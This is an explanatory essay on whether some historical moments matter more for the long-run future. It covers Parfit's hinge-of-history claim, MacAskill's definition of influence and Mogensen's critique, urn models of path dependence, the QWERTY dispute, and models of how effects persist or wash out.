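# Pivotal Moments and Branch Points in the Long-Run Future

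## Why some moments are thought to matter more than others

People who study the long-run future, the course of civilisation over thousands to billions of years, disagree about whether some periods matter much more than others. Those who think so believe that at certain times several very different futures are still possible, and that what people do then determines which one happens. Money or work would therefore do far more good at such a time than earlier or later. The best-known version of this view concerns the present. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, believed that humanity is now living through the most important centuries in its history, and philosophers have since debated whether he was right.

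The pattern is familiar on a smaller scale. On the night of 10–11 August 1945, with Japan close to surrender, American officials met in the Pentagon to work out which Allied army would accept the surrender of Japanese troops in each territory. They sent two colonels, Charles Bonesteel and Dean Rusk, into an adjoining room to find a line across Korea. The State Department wanted American forces as far north as possible, but few were available and Soviet troops could get there sooner. The colonels proposed the 38th parallel because it left the capital, Seoul, on the American side. This account comes from a note Rusk wrote from memory in 1950, now printed with the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Draft Memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. He recalled being somewhat surprised that the Soviets agreed, since he had thought they might insist on a line further south.

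The State Department intended the division to be temporary. In the memorandum, which the committee circulated less than two weeks after that meeting, an assistant secretary of state still planned to merge the administration of the two zones as soon as practicable and then place the whole country under a temporary four-power trusteeship. The merger never happened, and two states formed in 1948. The war of 1950–53 moved the border only a little, and the division has outlasted both Bonesteel, who died in 1977, and Rusk, who died in 1994. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) reports the South Korean central bank's estimate that the North's income per head in 2025 was about 3.6 percent of the South's. Yet before the division, the North had almost all of Korea's heavy manufacturing.

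The war and the later choices of both governments caused much of that gap, but the line determined which Koreans would live under which government. A line drawn one degree further south would have put Seoul in the Soviet zone. A few officials, working in a hurry on what they took to be a temporary military arrangement, affected the lives of later Koreans more than most Korean governments have since.

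### The claim about our own time

Korea's division has lasted about eighty years and concerns one peninsula, whereas Parfit's claim was about the whole species. He made it three times, each time more strongly. While explaining in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why the ethics of future generations deserves so much attention, he remarked that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and this time gave some reasons. The discoveries of the last two centuries had changed the world faster than ever before, and people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

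Parfit made the third statement in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, saying that we may be living in the most critical part of the history of the universe. He had added a premise, which seemed to him fairly likely, that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If other civilisations exist, the end of ours is a local loss, because another species may still fill the galaxies with worthwhile lives, but nobody else can do this if we are alone.

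In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) collected these passages and noted that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. The one argument MacAskill found is in the talk, where Parfit said that a large asteroid could end human history and that the danger will pass once people live on other planets. That is thin support for such a large claim, since MacAskill puts the yearly risk of such a collision at about one in a hundred million.

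The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) gave a fuller argument in *Pale Blue Dot*. (MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, though Parfit's first statement came ten years before this book.) Sagan defined "now" as the few centuries around the year in which someone reads him. He considered it extraordinary because, for the first time, a species can wipe itself out by its own actions and can also travel to other worlds. As evidence of the danger, he noted that chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Similarly, physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. Given these delays, Sagan thought technologies already under development probably carry dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

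He added that someone dropped at random into the Earth's history would have less than one chance in ten million of landing in this period, and concluded that "our leverage on the future is high just now." The odds support this conclusion less than they seem to, because they would be the same for any period of that length, even one in which nothing happened. Sagan's case depends mainly on the two new powers.

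Sagan knew of a statistical argument that pointed the other way. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, had proposed that we should assume there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe the world. If our moment is a random draw from the lifetime of the species, there is only a 2.5 percent chance that it falls within the first fortieth of that lifetime. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, so we can be 97.5 percent confident that the species will not last longer than forty times that, or 8 million years. A civilisation that endures for billions of years then looks very improbable. Sagan found that the argument had "a strange, vaporish quality". It uses only our age, but we also know that we have just acquired the means to destroy ourselves, which may leave us much less time than Gott's method implies, and just learned to leave our planet, which may give us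 much more. This reply gives a reason to treat our time as unusual, but it leaves open how much anyone alive today can do about the outcome, which is the part of Sagan's sentence about leverage that he defended least.

The claim has since gained supporters in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Toby Ord, who wrote a book on the risks to humanity's survival, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, have both endorsed it, according to the EA Forum's *Hinge of history*. But people believed their own time was decisive long before any of these writers. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states at once, because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill cites him as an example of how important the present seems to those who live in it. Li Si is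 a slightly awkward example because, although he exaggerated, he was partly right. Qin did conquer its rivals within a generation, and emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912.

### Two pictures of a decisive period

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that could lead someone to think that we live at the most important time in history. He calls one of them the Time of Perils, after Sagan's phrase for the stage in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it. Humanity entered that stage with nuclear weapons, and advances in synthetic biology will soon allow people to make new pathogens that could infect and kill everyone. On this view, within a few centuries people will either have become wise enough to control such technologies or have settled other planets, so that no single disaster can reach them all. The danger makes the present the most important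 time only if it is temporary and people can reduce it. If the risk of extinction stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and if the risk will be higher later, later generations will live at a more important time. MacAskill remarks that a high risk that nobody could reduce would interest historians but would give no guidance on what to do.

MacAskill calls the other worldview Value Lock-In. On this view, the decisive event is the invention of a technology that lets whoever is in control at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers most closely associated with this view, think the technology will be artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings. In MacAskill's summary of their view, people build a system that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps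 days or weeks the system is more intelligent than the rest of humanity combined. It can then do what it wants with the resources of the accessible universe. Human preferences determine what happens from then on if its makers managed to give it human values; otherwise, its own goals do. A sudden leap like this is only one of several ways AI might make early choices permanent.

The two pictures can overlap, since an AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone, but success means something different in each. Someone worried about a dangerous passage wants humanity to survive it, and can leave our descendants to decide what to do afterwards. If values can be locked in, survival is not enough, because a civilisation could last for a billion years under values that a small group happened to hold in one decade.

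### Expected value and the size of the future

Both pictures give great weight to people who do not exist yet. The reasoning uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor has $1 million. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that bednets against malaria save one life for about $4,000, so spending the money on nets would save about 250 people. Suppose the same money could instead lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in a billion. In the smallest of the paper's scenarios for humanity's survival, an Earthbound civilisation lasts a million years with ten billion lives in each century, or 100 trillion lives in total. One billionth of that is an expected gain of 100,000 lives, 400 times what the nets achieve.

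The cut of one in a billion is an invented figure, and the answer depends on it. If the same million dollars lowered the risk by only one in a trillion, the expected gain would be 100 lives, and the nets would be the better choice. The cut that a million dollars buys could easily be a thousand times larger in a century with good opportunities to reduce the risk than in a century without them, while the number of future people at stake stays much the same.

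Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are a main factor, or the main one, in how good our actions are. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base this view on the observation that an enormous number of people could live in the future, and on the moral claim that the importance of what happens to people does not depend on when it happens. The donor's calculation includes both, and also assumes that it is good for additional people to exist, which some philosophers deny.

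An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that never ends. Parfit showed why such risks might belong in a separate category by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills almost everyone, and a war that kills everyone. Going from the first outcome to the second adds far more deaths than going from the second to the third, but Parfit held that the change from the second to the third is the far greater loss because, as the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* explains, only total extinction prevents all later generations from being born.

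In an expected value calculation, the largest scenario tends to dominate the sum even when it is improbable, which makes many readers uneasy. Greaves and MacAskill consider someone who gives a 1 percent chance to a future with a trillion people per century for 100 million years. That future would contain 10,000 times as many people as the Earthbound one in the example, so even at 1 percent it multiplies the expected number of people by about a hundred. They concede that their case may depend on a controversial view about how to treat very small probabilities. Anyone who rejects that view can still think that some moments matter more than others, but will be less willing to let a remote chance of a vast future outweigh saving 250 people who would otherwise die of malaria.

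### What depends on the answer

People's views on whether and why the present is pivotal affect which problems they work on. Parfit concluded that "what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." Someone who believes humanity is passing through a dangerous period will favour work on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Someone who expects values to become fixed will care more about who controls advanced AI and what goals it has. If the present is not special, there is a good case for slower work that would leave later people better placed to act, such as research into ethics or into how civilisations recover from disasters.

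How much the present matters also affects whether to act now or save. MacAskill notes that money invested at a real return of 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Much of that growth would only match the growth of the world economy, but if the return is one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold. The delay itself matters little to a longtermist, since 200 years are 0.02 percent of the million-year future in the example. This creates a presumption in favour of saving, and the most direct way to overturn it is to show that present opportunities are so good that a much larger sum could not match them later. MacAskill does not think anyone has shown this. He concludes that people who want to do the most good should generally invest, and he counts efforts to increase the number of people who share that aim as investment.

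Parfit wrote about the next few centuries, so a donor could agree with him and still put money in a fund to be spent in 2150. The case for spending it now requires the narrower and stronger claim that people alive today can do far more with it than people who come later.

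## What it means for a moment to be pivotal

Writers tend to confuse four notions when they discuss pivotal moments. Danger is the probability of a terrible outcome in a given period. Stakes are the difference in value between the period's possible outcomes. Openness is the range of long-run outcomes that are still possible. Influence is how much expected good one more unit of resources does if somebody spends it directly at that moment instead of saving it. Knowing the danger or the stakes of the present is not enough to tell whether people alive today can do more good with a donation than later people can.

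Suppose that a huge asteroid is heading towards the Earth and nobody can deflect it. The danger is very great, and the stakes include everyone who might have lived afterwards, but nobody has any influence over whether it hits. Openness is harder to judge, because astronomers who have not finished calculating the orbit will regard both a hit and a miss as possible, even though the orbit already determines which will happen.

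Europeans in 1600 faced the risk of an asteroid collision, but, as MacAskill notes, they did not know about it and could have done nothing if they had. He reports that astronomers have now found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 percent of those more than one kilometre across, and that there are many ways to deflect one. The chance that a large asteroid arrives in a given year is much the same as it was in 1600, but people are now better able to prevent a collision.

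Influence can also be high when danger is low. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) imagined that asteroids and supervolcanoes were the main threats to humanity. In this scenario, people could do little about these threats before the twentieth century, and space settlements would make humanity safe from them after the twenty-first. Only people living between those dates could reduce the risk, so theirs would be a critical period even if the risk were unusually small at the time.

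### MacAskill's definition

MacAskill chose his definition to help people decide whether to give now or later. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources on direct work then. In the 2019 post, he imagined choosing between two altruists who live at different times, care about the long-run future and must spend what they receive on direct work. The more influential time is that of the altruist you would rather give the unit to. Since a dollar means little in most of history, his working unit was a megajoule of stored energy, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

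The words "a unit" matter because a period can be momentous as a whole and still offer the next donor very little. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but by MacAskill's figure only a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have made more difference then. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas MacAskill credits, added in the comments that influence also falls as a field becomes more crowded. The eradication of smallpox did far more good for its cost than typical global health work does now, and founding a new field of research achieves more per person than enlarging an established one by 1 percent.

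Ordinary words don't make this distinction clear. People on the forum called the property "hingeyness". When MacAskill polled readers for a better term, "pivotality" came first with 17 votes. "Influentialness", which he later adopted, got seven. Shulman complained that none of the candidates conveyed that the measure was per unit of resources.

Even a single date is too coarse a unit for measuring influence, because people alive at the same time have different opportunities. The present may offer excellent opportunities to protect the long-run future, but a rural farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to them. MacAskill therefore attaches influence to a person at a time, which allows him to ask who should receive resources as well as when. This also answers a reader's objection to the earlier definition, that "an altruist living at that time" does not specify whom to imagine,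 when someone who could launch a nuclear weapon has far more influence than a poor farmer alive on the same day.

A person's influence depends on the good they can do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill's example is someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will go on to do, has an opportunity to discourage him from entering politics, and lets it pass. The definition counts this person as highly influential, even though history went exactly as it would have without them. A donor who wants to know what opportunities exist should not rate an opportunity lower because somebody else wasted it, so this result is reasonable even if it may sound odd.

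Influence also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape humanity's whole future but could not have known it. He calls such a time "pivotal" but denies that the hunter-gatherer was influential. In this report, a branch point is a moment before which several long-run outcomes are open and after which the range is much narrower. It is a pivotal moment if those outcomes differ very greatly in value, whether or not anyone alive could know it.

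Shulman argued that hunter-gatherers could do more to speed up technological progress than anyone can now. MacAskill replied that they could not have known that innovation was a good way to help people in the distant future, and that nobody had the concept of expected value before the seventeenth century. The person in 1910 differs from the hunter-gatherers mainly because he or she has been told the future. Without that knowledge, this person would know Hitler only as a young painter in Vienna, and would have the same power to change the century but no reason to use it. The two colonels who divided Korea were in a similar position, since they thought the line they were drawing was temporary.

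MacAskill holds that when we compare ourselves with people who know more than we do, we should still calculate with our own probabilities. Suppose that using some money well would be worth 1 and that otherwise it would do no good. You think you have a 60 percent chance of using it well, and that a certain later person has an 80 percent chance. By your own estimate, the money is worth 0.6 if you use it and 0.8 if they do, so you should pass it on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2.

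The same method applies if the later person may have different opportunities. If your best option is worth 1 and theirs is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the expected value of passing the money on is 1.25. If the chance of the better option is 10 percent, the expected value falls to 0.65, and spending the money yourself is better. MacAskill admits this is a rather cold-hearted way to think about future people, since it treats them as machines for turning resources into good outcomes.

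Finally, only direct spending counts toward a generation's influence. If money reliably grows, an earlier generation can always match a later one by investing and handing over the larger sum. Counting investment would therefore make earlier people more influential almost automatically, and the comparison could not help anyone decide whether to invest. So when MacAskill claims that earlier generations had less influence than we do, he means that they could do less good by spending directly. They might still have done a great deal of good by saving for us.

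### A rough formula

A simple product captures most of this. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

influence ≈ change in probability per unit of effort × difference in value between the branches × chance that the effect lasts

The first factor in comparing two moments is how much one unit of effort at each would be expected to change the chance of reaching the better branch.

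| | Change in probability | Difference in value | Chance of lasting | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment A | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Moment B | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Ten times as much is at stake at moment A as at moment B, but effort at moment B does 18 times as much good because it shifts the probability a hundred times as far and its effect is 1.8 times as likely to last. For effort at the two moments to do equal good, the difference in value at moment A would have to be 18,000.

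The level of danger limits how far people can shift the probability, because nobody can cut a 1 percent risk by more than one percentage point, but it is not a separate factor. A 50 percent risk that nobody can change adds nothing to anyone's influence, which is why the asteroid scores zero despite the enormous stakes. Openness is similarly a precondition, because effort cannot change the probability of an outcome that is already certain.

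The hunter-gatherer scores close to zero for a different reason. He could change the probability a lot, but he does not know in which direction. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one does equal harm, and he is equally likely to make either, his expected gain is zero. Knowledge is worth more under this assumption than in MacAskill's example, where a wrong decision only wastes the money. A 60 percent chance of being right is worth 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2, and an 80 percent chance is worth 0.6, so the better-informed person does three times as much expected good, compared with a third more in MacAskill's example.

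The formula is crude. It leaves out the value of an effect that does good for a century and then fades, and the first factor shrinks as more people work on the same problem. That factor is also the hardest to estimate. If effort at moment B changes the probability by only 0.000005, its influence drops to 0.00045, slightly less than moment A's. An error of that size would not be surprising in a guess about the distant future, whereas the stakes at both moments might be fairly clear. This may be one reason people who argue that a moment is decisive usually spend more time on the stakes.

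### Mogensen's objections

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the definition is ambiguous in ways that affect MacAskill's conclusions. (He also criticises MacAskill's argument from prior probability, which is a separate matter.)

He begins by asking whose beliefs should count. MacAskill states that the probabilities are ours, yet he gives people in the past little influence because they knew so little. Their ignorance kept them from seeing which option was best, but it doesn't reduce the expected good of their options by our reckoning, since we have hindsight and a scientific education. The hunter-gatherer could do an enormous amount of good by our probabilities, though not by his own. MacAskill concludes that he could not, which conflicts with the rule that the probabilities are ours.

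Mogensen finds a similar problem with moral beliefs. MacAskill considers moral progress the most important reason why people today have more influence than Europeans did in 1600, when torture was common and most people thought slavery natural. But if influence depends on what people can do rather than what they do, mistaken values should not lower it, because they only make people less likely to choose the best option.

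Mogensen offers a repair, for which he thanks Ben Eggleston and an anonymous referee. He suggests asking how much good a person would have done if they had tried to do the most good. We use their factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own to value the result. This gives the verdicts MacAskill wants. The hunter-gatherer would have tried to help in some ordinary way and missed his opportunity, while the person in 1910 would have talked to Hitler. We can also restore the emphasis on direct spending by imagining people trying to do the most good by that means alone. Mogensen considers this an unnatural aim to attribute to anyone in the past, but he does not think it defeats the proposal.

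It is still unclear how much we should change about the people we imagine. In the comments on the 2019 post, Shulman pointed out that there was no community of longtermist altruists in earlier centuries, so we have to add some, and the result depends on what else we add with them. He thought that an altruist in 1600 should have supported science and the Enlightenment. MacAskill doubted that anyone then could have recognised this as a good way to influence the long-run future. Adding altruists does not settle this disagreement, since someone who merely wished to do the most good in 1600 might well have spent their money on saving souls.

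A reader of the post had suggested a test close to Mogensen's repair, measuring the difference between what a person actually did and what they would have done as a longtermist altruist. The two tests can give very different answers. The reader's example was a disputed claim that as few as 70 people first settled North America. In so small a group, one person's help in hunting a bison might have decided whether everyone survived. That person could be very influential by Mogensen's test, because someone trying to do good would have joined the hunt, but their influence is about zero by the reader's test, because they would have joined it anyway.

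Mogensen thinks the most serious problem is the distinction between direct spending and investment. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, yet he mentions shaping lasting values through religious institutions as a possible exception to the lack of opportunities for direct influence in 1600. It is unclear why persuading people to become altruists should count as investment while persuading them to abolish torture counts as direct spending. Nor is it clear how to classify money spent on recruiting altruists, or time spent on making existing ones more powerful.

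A longtermist cannot define investment as any use of resources meant to bring about something good in the distant future, because almost everything a longtermist does has that purpose. The definition would settle whether to spend or invest, which MacAskill regards as an open question. Work to prevent human extinction is especially hard to classify. It seems to be the clearest case of direct spending, but one commenter called it "the mother of all punting strategies", since its main effect is to ensure that later people exist and can make their own decisions.

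Another commenter answered that preventing extinction benefits all later generations alike, whereas saving and recruiting do good mainly through the people who live at the most influential times. This is the most promising criterion in the discussion, but MacAskill conceded that the distinction is not as crisp as it should be. He described spreading a religion as a mixture of direct work and investment, closer to investment, and decided that he should not have counted the period when the major world religions formed as one of the most influential times. He later mentioned religious institutions in 1600, which fits poorly with that decision.

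The definition has one more ambiguity. Mogensen asks whether a time is influential when direct spending does a lot of good, or when it does much more good than investment. Suppose a dollar did one unit of good in 1600, whether spent or invested, and does ten units today, again either way. Direct spending has become ten times as valuable, but it still has no advantage over investment. A donor choosing between the two needs to know about that advantage, and Mogensen thinks MacAskill's reasoning tracks only the value of direct spending.

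A defender of MacAskill could reply that if investing simply means leaving money for someone to spend directly later, its value is that person's influence multiplied by the amount they receive. In the example, a dollar invested in 1600 does one unit of good and a dollar spent today does ten, so the fund must have lost nine-tenths of its value. That could easily happen over four centuries. But when savings survive, an increase in the value of direct spending is a reason to wait.

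For someone deciding what to do now, the problem about beliefs mostly disappears, because the same person is acting and judging. It remains for comparisons between the present and the past, which MacAskill's argument from the historical trend requires. The line between spending and investment will probably stay blurred, but a donor can still compare particular options, such as a grant for vaccine research this year and a fund that pays out in 2100. Mogensen acknowledges that the writers MacAskill criticises are even less clear about what they mean by importance.

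### Counting the outcomes still open

Many people find it more natural to ask how much of the future is still undecided than how much good a dollar can do. The EA Forum defines the hinge of history as a time when humanity has disproportionate influence over the long-term future, but doesn't specify whether this influence belongs to humanity as a whole or to each person. *A Toy Model of Hingeyness*, a post on the forum, uses a branching tree of choices to distinguish several things people might mean by the term.

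In its simplest tree, the first year is worth 1 and leads to a year worth either 3 or 2. The year worth 3 leads to a final year worth 0 or 6, and the year worth 2 leads to one worth 7 or 8. The four possible histories add up to 4, 10, 10 and 11. The best and worst totals still possible are 7 apart before the first choice, 6 apart after choosing the year worth 3, and 1 apart after choosing the year worth 2.

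If influence were the width of this range, no one could have more influence than the earliest people, because later choices can only select among the outcomes that earlier choices left open. Mogensen similarly asks how anyone could be more influential than the people who came before them and shaped their world. He answers that, under MacAskill's definition, what past people achieved by changing later people's opportunities and goals can count as investment and so be left out of their influence.

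A better reason to reject the width of the range, given by a commenter on *A Toy Model of Hingeyness*, is that having many possible futures ahead of you does not mean you control them. Suppose 11 players take turns to play a 0 or a 1, each seeing all the earlier moves, and everyone wins a prize if the final number of 1s is odd. Both outcomes are open when the first player moves, but whatever she does, the last player can still decide the result.

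The post also suggests measuring how much the range narrows when someone makes a choice. This works better in the game, where the range does not narrow until the last move, and it is close to the definition of a branch point. But it ignores what the chooser knows, so the hunter-gatherer would score very highly. Another proposal is to measure how polarised the outcomes are, which is high when very good and very bad futures are both likely and anything in between is unlikely. According to the post, this is probably what most people mean by the hinge of history. It combines danger with stakes, but it would also give a high score to a time when an asteroid that nobody could deflect had an even chance of hitting the Earth.

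The commenter allowed one exception in the game. If all the later players will play their favourite numbers regardless of the prize, and the first player knows those numbers, she can decide the result. The tree of possible moves is the same as before, so her influence depends on what the later players will do and how well she can predict it, neither of which appears in the tree.

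## How an early choice can fix a later outcome

An outcome is path dependent if it would have been different had earlier events gone differently. Korea's border fits this definition, but so does nearly everything else in history, so the label doesn't show whether an early event mattered more than a later one. Economists who study competing technologies use a simple model that makes it easy to calculate how the effects of early and later events differ.

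### An urn with a memory

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. Similarly, each household that bought a VHS recorder gave video shops a reason to stock VHS tapes, which gave its neighbours a reason to buy VHS too. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, apply the urn model to the contest between VHS and its rival Betamax. They start from a theorem, proved by the mathematician George Pólya in 1930, that the share of red balls eventually settles at a stable value. If the urn began with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Nobody can predict the final share at the start, but after a few hundred draws the share hardly changes.

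Most of the result depends on the first few draws. Uncertainty about the final share is usually measured by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. On average, the first draw removes one third of the variance and the first ten draws remove five sixths. In general, n draws remove n/(n + 2) of it, so all the draws after the hundredth account for only 2 percent. After a single draw, the colour that came up has a three in four chance of ending up in the majority.

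Someone who wants more red balls should therefore act early. One extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share from 0.50 to 0.67. In an urn that already holds 50 of each colour, the same ball raises it only to 0.505, so the increase is about 34 times larger at the start. The effect depends on the number of balls in the urn, not on the date, so an urn that fills slowly stays easy to influence for longer.

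Pólya's urn usually leaves both colours with a sizeable share, whereas some technologies drive out their rivals completely. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied stronger versions, in which a technology with 60 percent of the market might win 70 percent of new buyers, so that its lead grows until it has them all. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, set out his best-known model. Two types of buyer arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other B. Each buyer gets a fixed benefit from a technology, plus a further benefit for every earlier buyer who chose it. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if

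a + s × (earlier buyers of A) > b + s × (earlier buyers of B)

where a and b are the fixed benefits of A and B to that buyer and s is the value of each earlier buyer.

Suppose that half the buyers prefer technology A by 10 points, the other half prefer technology B by 20 points, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. B is better overall, because the people who prefer it gain more from it than the others lose. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, everyone chooses A from then on. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 10 ahead. Until then the lead follows a random walk, and the standard formula gives A, the worse technology, 11 chances in 32 of taking the whole market, or about one in three. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict from supply and demand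 and hard to reverse with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

### Where the urn misleads

Early events have lasting effects in these models because each success makes further success more likely. If people instead turn away from whatever has become common, the effects of early accidents cancel out. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) gives the example of England under the early Stuarts, when eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat one year depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each man held it about equally often. Similarly, an event can change the next decade without changing the long run. The gold strike in California affected which regions of the American West filled up in the 1850s, but settlers from Ohio would probably have reached California eventually without it.

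The urn also ignores the order of events, which historians usually think matters a great deal. Three red draws among the first ten have the same effect whenever they come. Path dependence can also result largely from a temporary ban on one option, rather than from success that breeds success. Page cites an example from the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from attracting workers with higher pay but allowed them to offer benefits, so firms offered health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, and the practice outlived the controls.

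Another unrealistic feature is that no ball ever changes colour. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (Holehouse and Pollitt, 2022) analyses a model in which people tend to follow the majority but can revise their choices. In this model, a group can stay with the worse option for a very long time, but not forever. People who cared about everyone's welfare were more likely than selfish people to get stuck with it, because they coordinated more strongly on whatever the group was doing.

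Even when the urn is the right model, researchers may not be able to tell from the historical record. If a coin's chance of landing heads is a random number between 0 and 1, repeated tosses will produce the same statistical pattern as the red and black draws. Yet no toss affects any other, and the coin's bias determines the long-run share from the start. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which past success causes later success, there is another in which fixed differences in talent produce the same records. When one technology beats another, researchers therefore cannot tell from sales figures alone whether it was lucky or better. They need an independent measure of quality, which is why economists have argued for decades about typing speeds on different keyboard layouts.

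### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s. According to the familiar account, which Dolfsma and Leydesdorff accept, its designers wanted to stop typewriter keys from jamming. Typists then learned the layout and offices bought machines they could use, so QWERTY remained the standard long after jamming stopped being a problem. The economist Paul David made QWERTY the classic case of path dependence in 1985. He argued that the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was much faster, and cited US Navy trials in which the cost of retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

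Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy trials were poorly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 government study, in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who spent the same time practising on QWERTY. They also argued more broadly that a seriously inferior standard creates an opportunity for profit, since a firm that could make its typists much faster would pay to retrain them. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff still side with David, and describe his critics as defending the premise that markets reach an equilibrium. Even if that description is right, it doesn't address the evidence about typing speeds, on which the critics seem to have the better case.

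Both sides accept that the layout has lasted for about 150 years, but they disagree about how much harm it has done. If the best alternative is only slightly faster, the choice of keyboard was a branch point but nowhere near a pivotal moment. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an arbitrary early choice can last, but not that a very bad one can. It also had to survive in a market where anyone can sell a better keyboard. Such competition hardly affects a national border, or a government that can imprison its rivals.

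### Lock-in and persistent path dependence

Writers often use "lock-in" for an outcome that nobody can escape. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) reports that David himself warned against reading the term too literally. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having more than a trivial probability.

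MacAskill, who discusses this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls it the best he knows but would rather avoid the term "lock-in". To most people it suggests a trap, but in some of the cases that worry him most, rulers could change their society and never want to. Defining lock-in as a state that probably persists doesn't work well either. A loose standard for persistence covers too many cases, while a strict one excludes a society locked into an endless cycle of boom and bust. Some events also shape everything afterwards without making any state of the world permanent. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which country had won could still matter in the distant future.

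The definition also has no sharp boundary, because "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree. The first draw from the urn removes a third of the uncertainty about the final share, and it isn't obvious whether that is enough to count. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future will also fall by about a third this century.

He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and sets three conditions for it:

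1. The effect is path dependent, so it could easily have failed to occur.
2. It is extremely persistent, which means that it is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, even if that lifetime is very long.
3. It makes a predictable difference to the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

The 38th parallel meets the first condition. It fails the second because eighty years is far too short, and the third because the two colonels could not have foreseen its effects. Other effects last but don't matter. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney mentions burying an object that will not corrode, which may well be in the same place in a million years without making anyone better off.

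### Washing out

Many people doubt that anyone can meet all three conditions. They expect the effects of our actions to fade until the distant future is no different in expectation from what it would have been anyway. History seems to support them, since empires and moral codes have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. MacAskill replies that past turbulence does not guarantee future turbulence. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then comes to rest in one slot.

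Tarsney makes the objection precise with a model of an altruist who tries to put the world into a better state and hopes it will stay there. Two kinds of event can cancel the effect. The world may fall back into the worse state, as when a later government repeals a good law. Or it may reach the better state without the altruist's help, as when another government would have passed the same law a few decades later. The second kind, which people tend to forget, cancels the effect just as completely, because from then on the world is the same as it would have been without the altruist.

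If the chance of such an event is the same every century, the average life of an effect, in centuries, is one divided by that chance. An effect lasts about 10,000 years on average if the chance is 1 percent per century, and about 1,000 years if it is 10 percent. Even 10,000 years is only a hundredth of the million-year future in the earlier donor example, and at 1 percent per century an effect has practically no chance of lasting the full million years.

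Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million, on health programmes in poor countries or on reducing existential risk. He deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the second option. He assumes that if humanity spent all its working hours for a thousand years on reducing the risk, it would improve its chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of those hours, so it improves the chance by two in 100 trillion. He also counts only benefits that come after the first thousand years. The table gives his results as multiples of the good that the health programmes would do, so spending on existential risk is better wherever the figure is above 1.

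| Chance of cancellation per century | Average life of the effect | Value if people settle other stars | Value if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| About 1% | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| About 0.1% | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| About 0.01% | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

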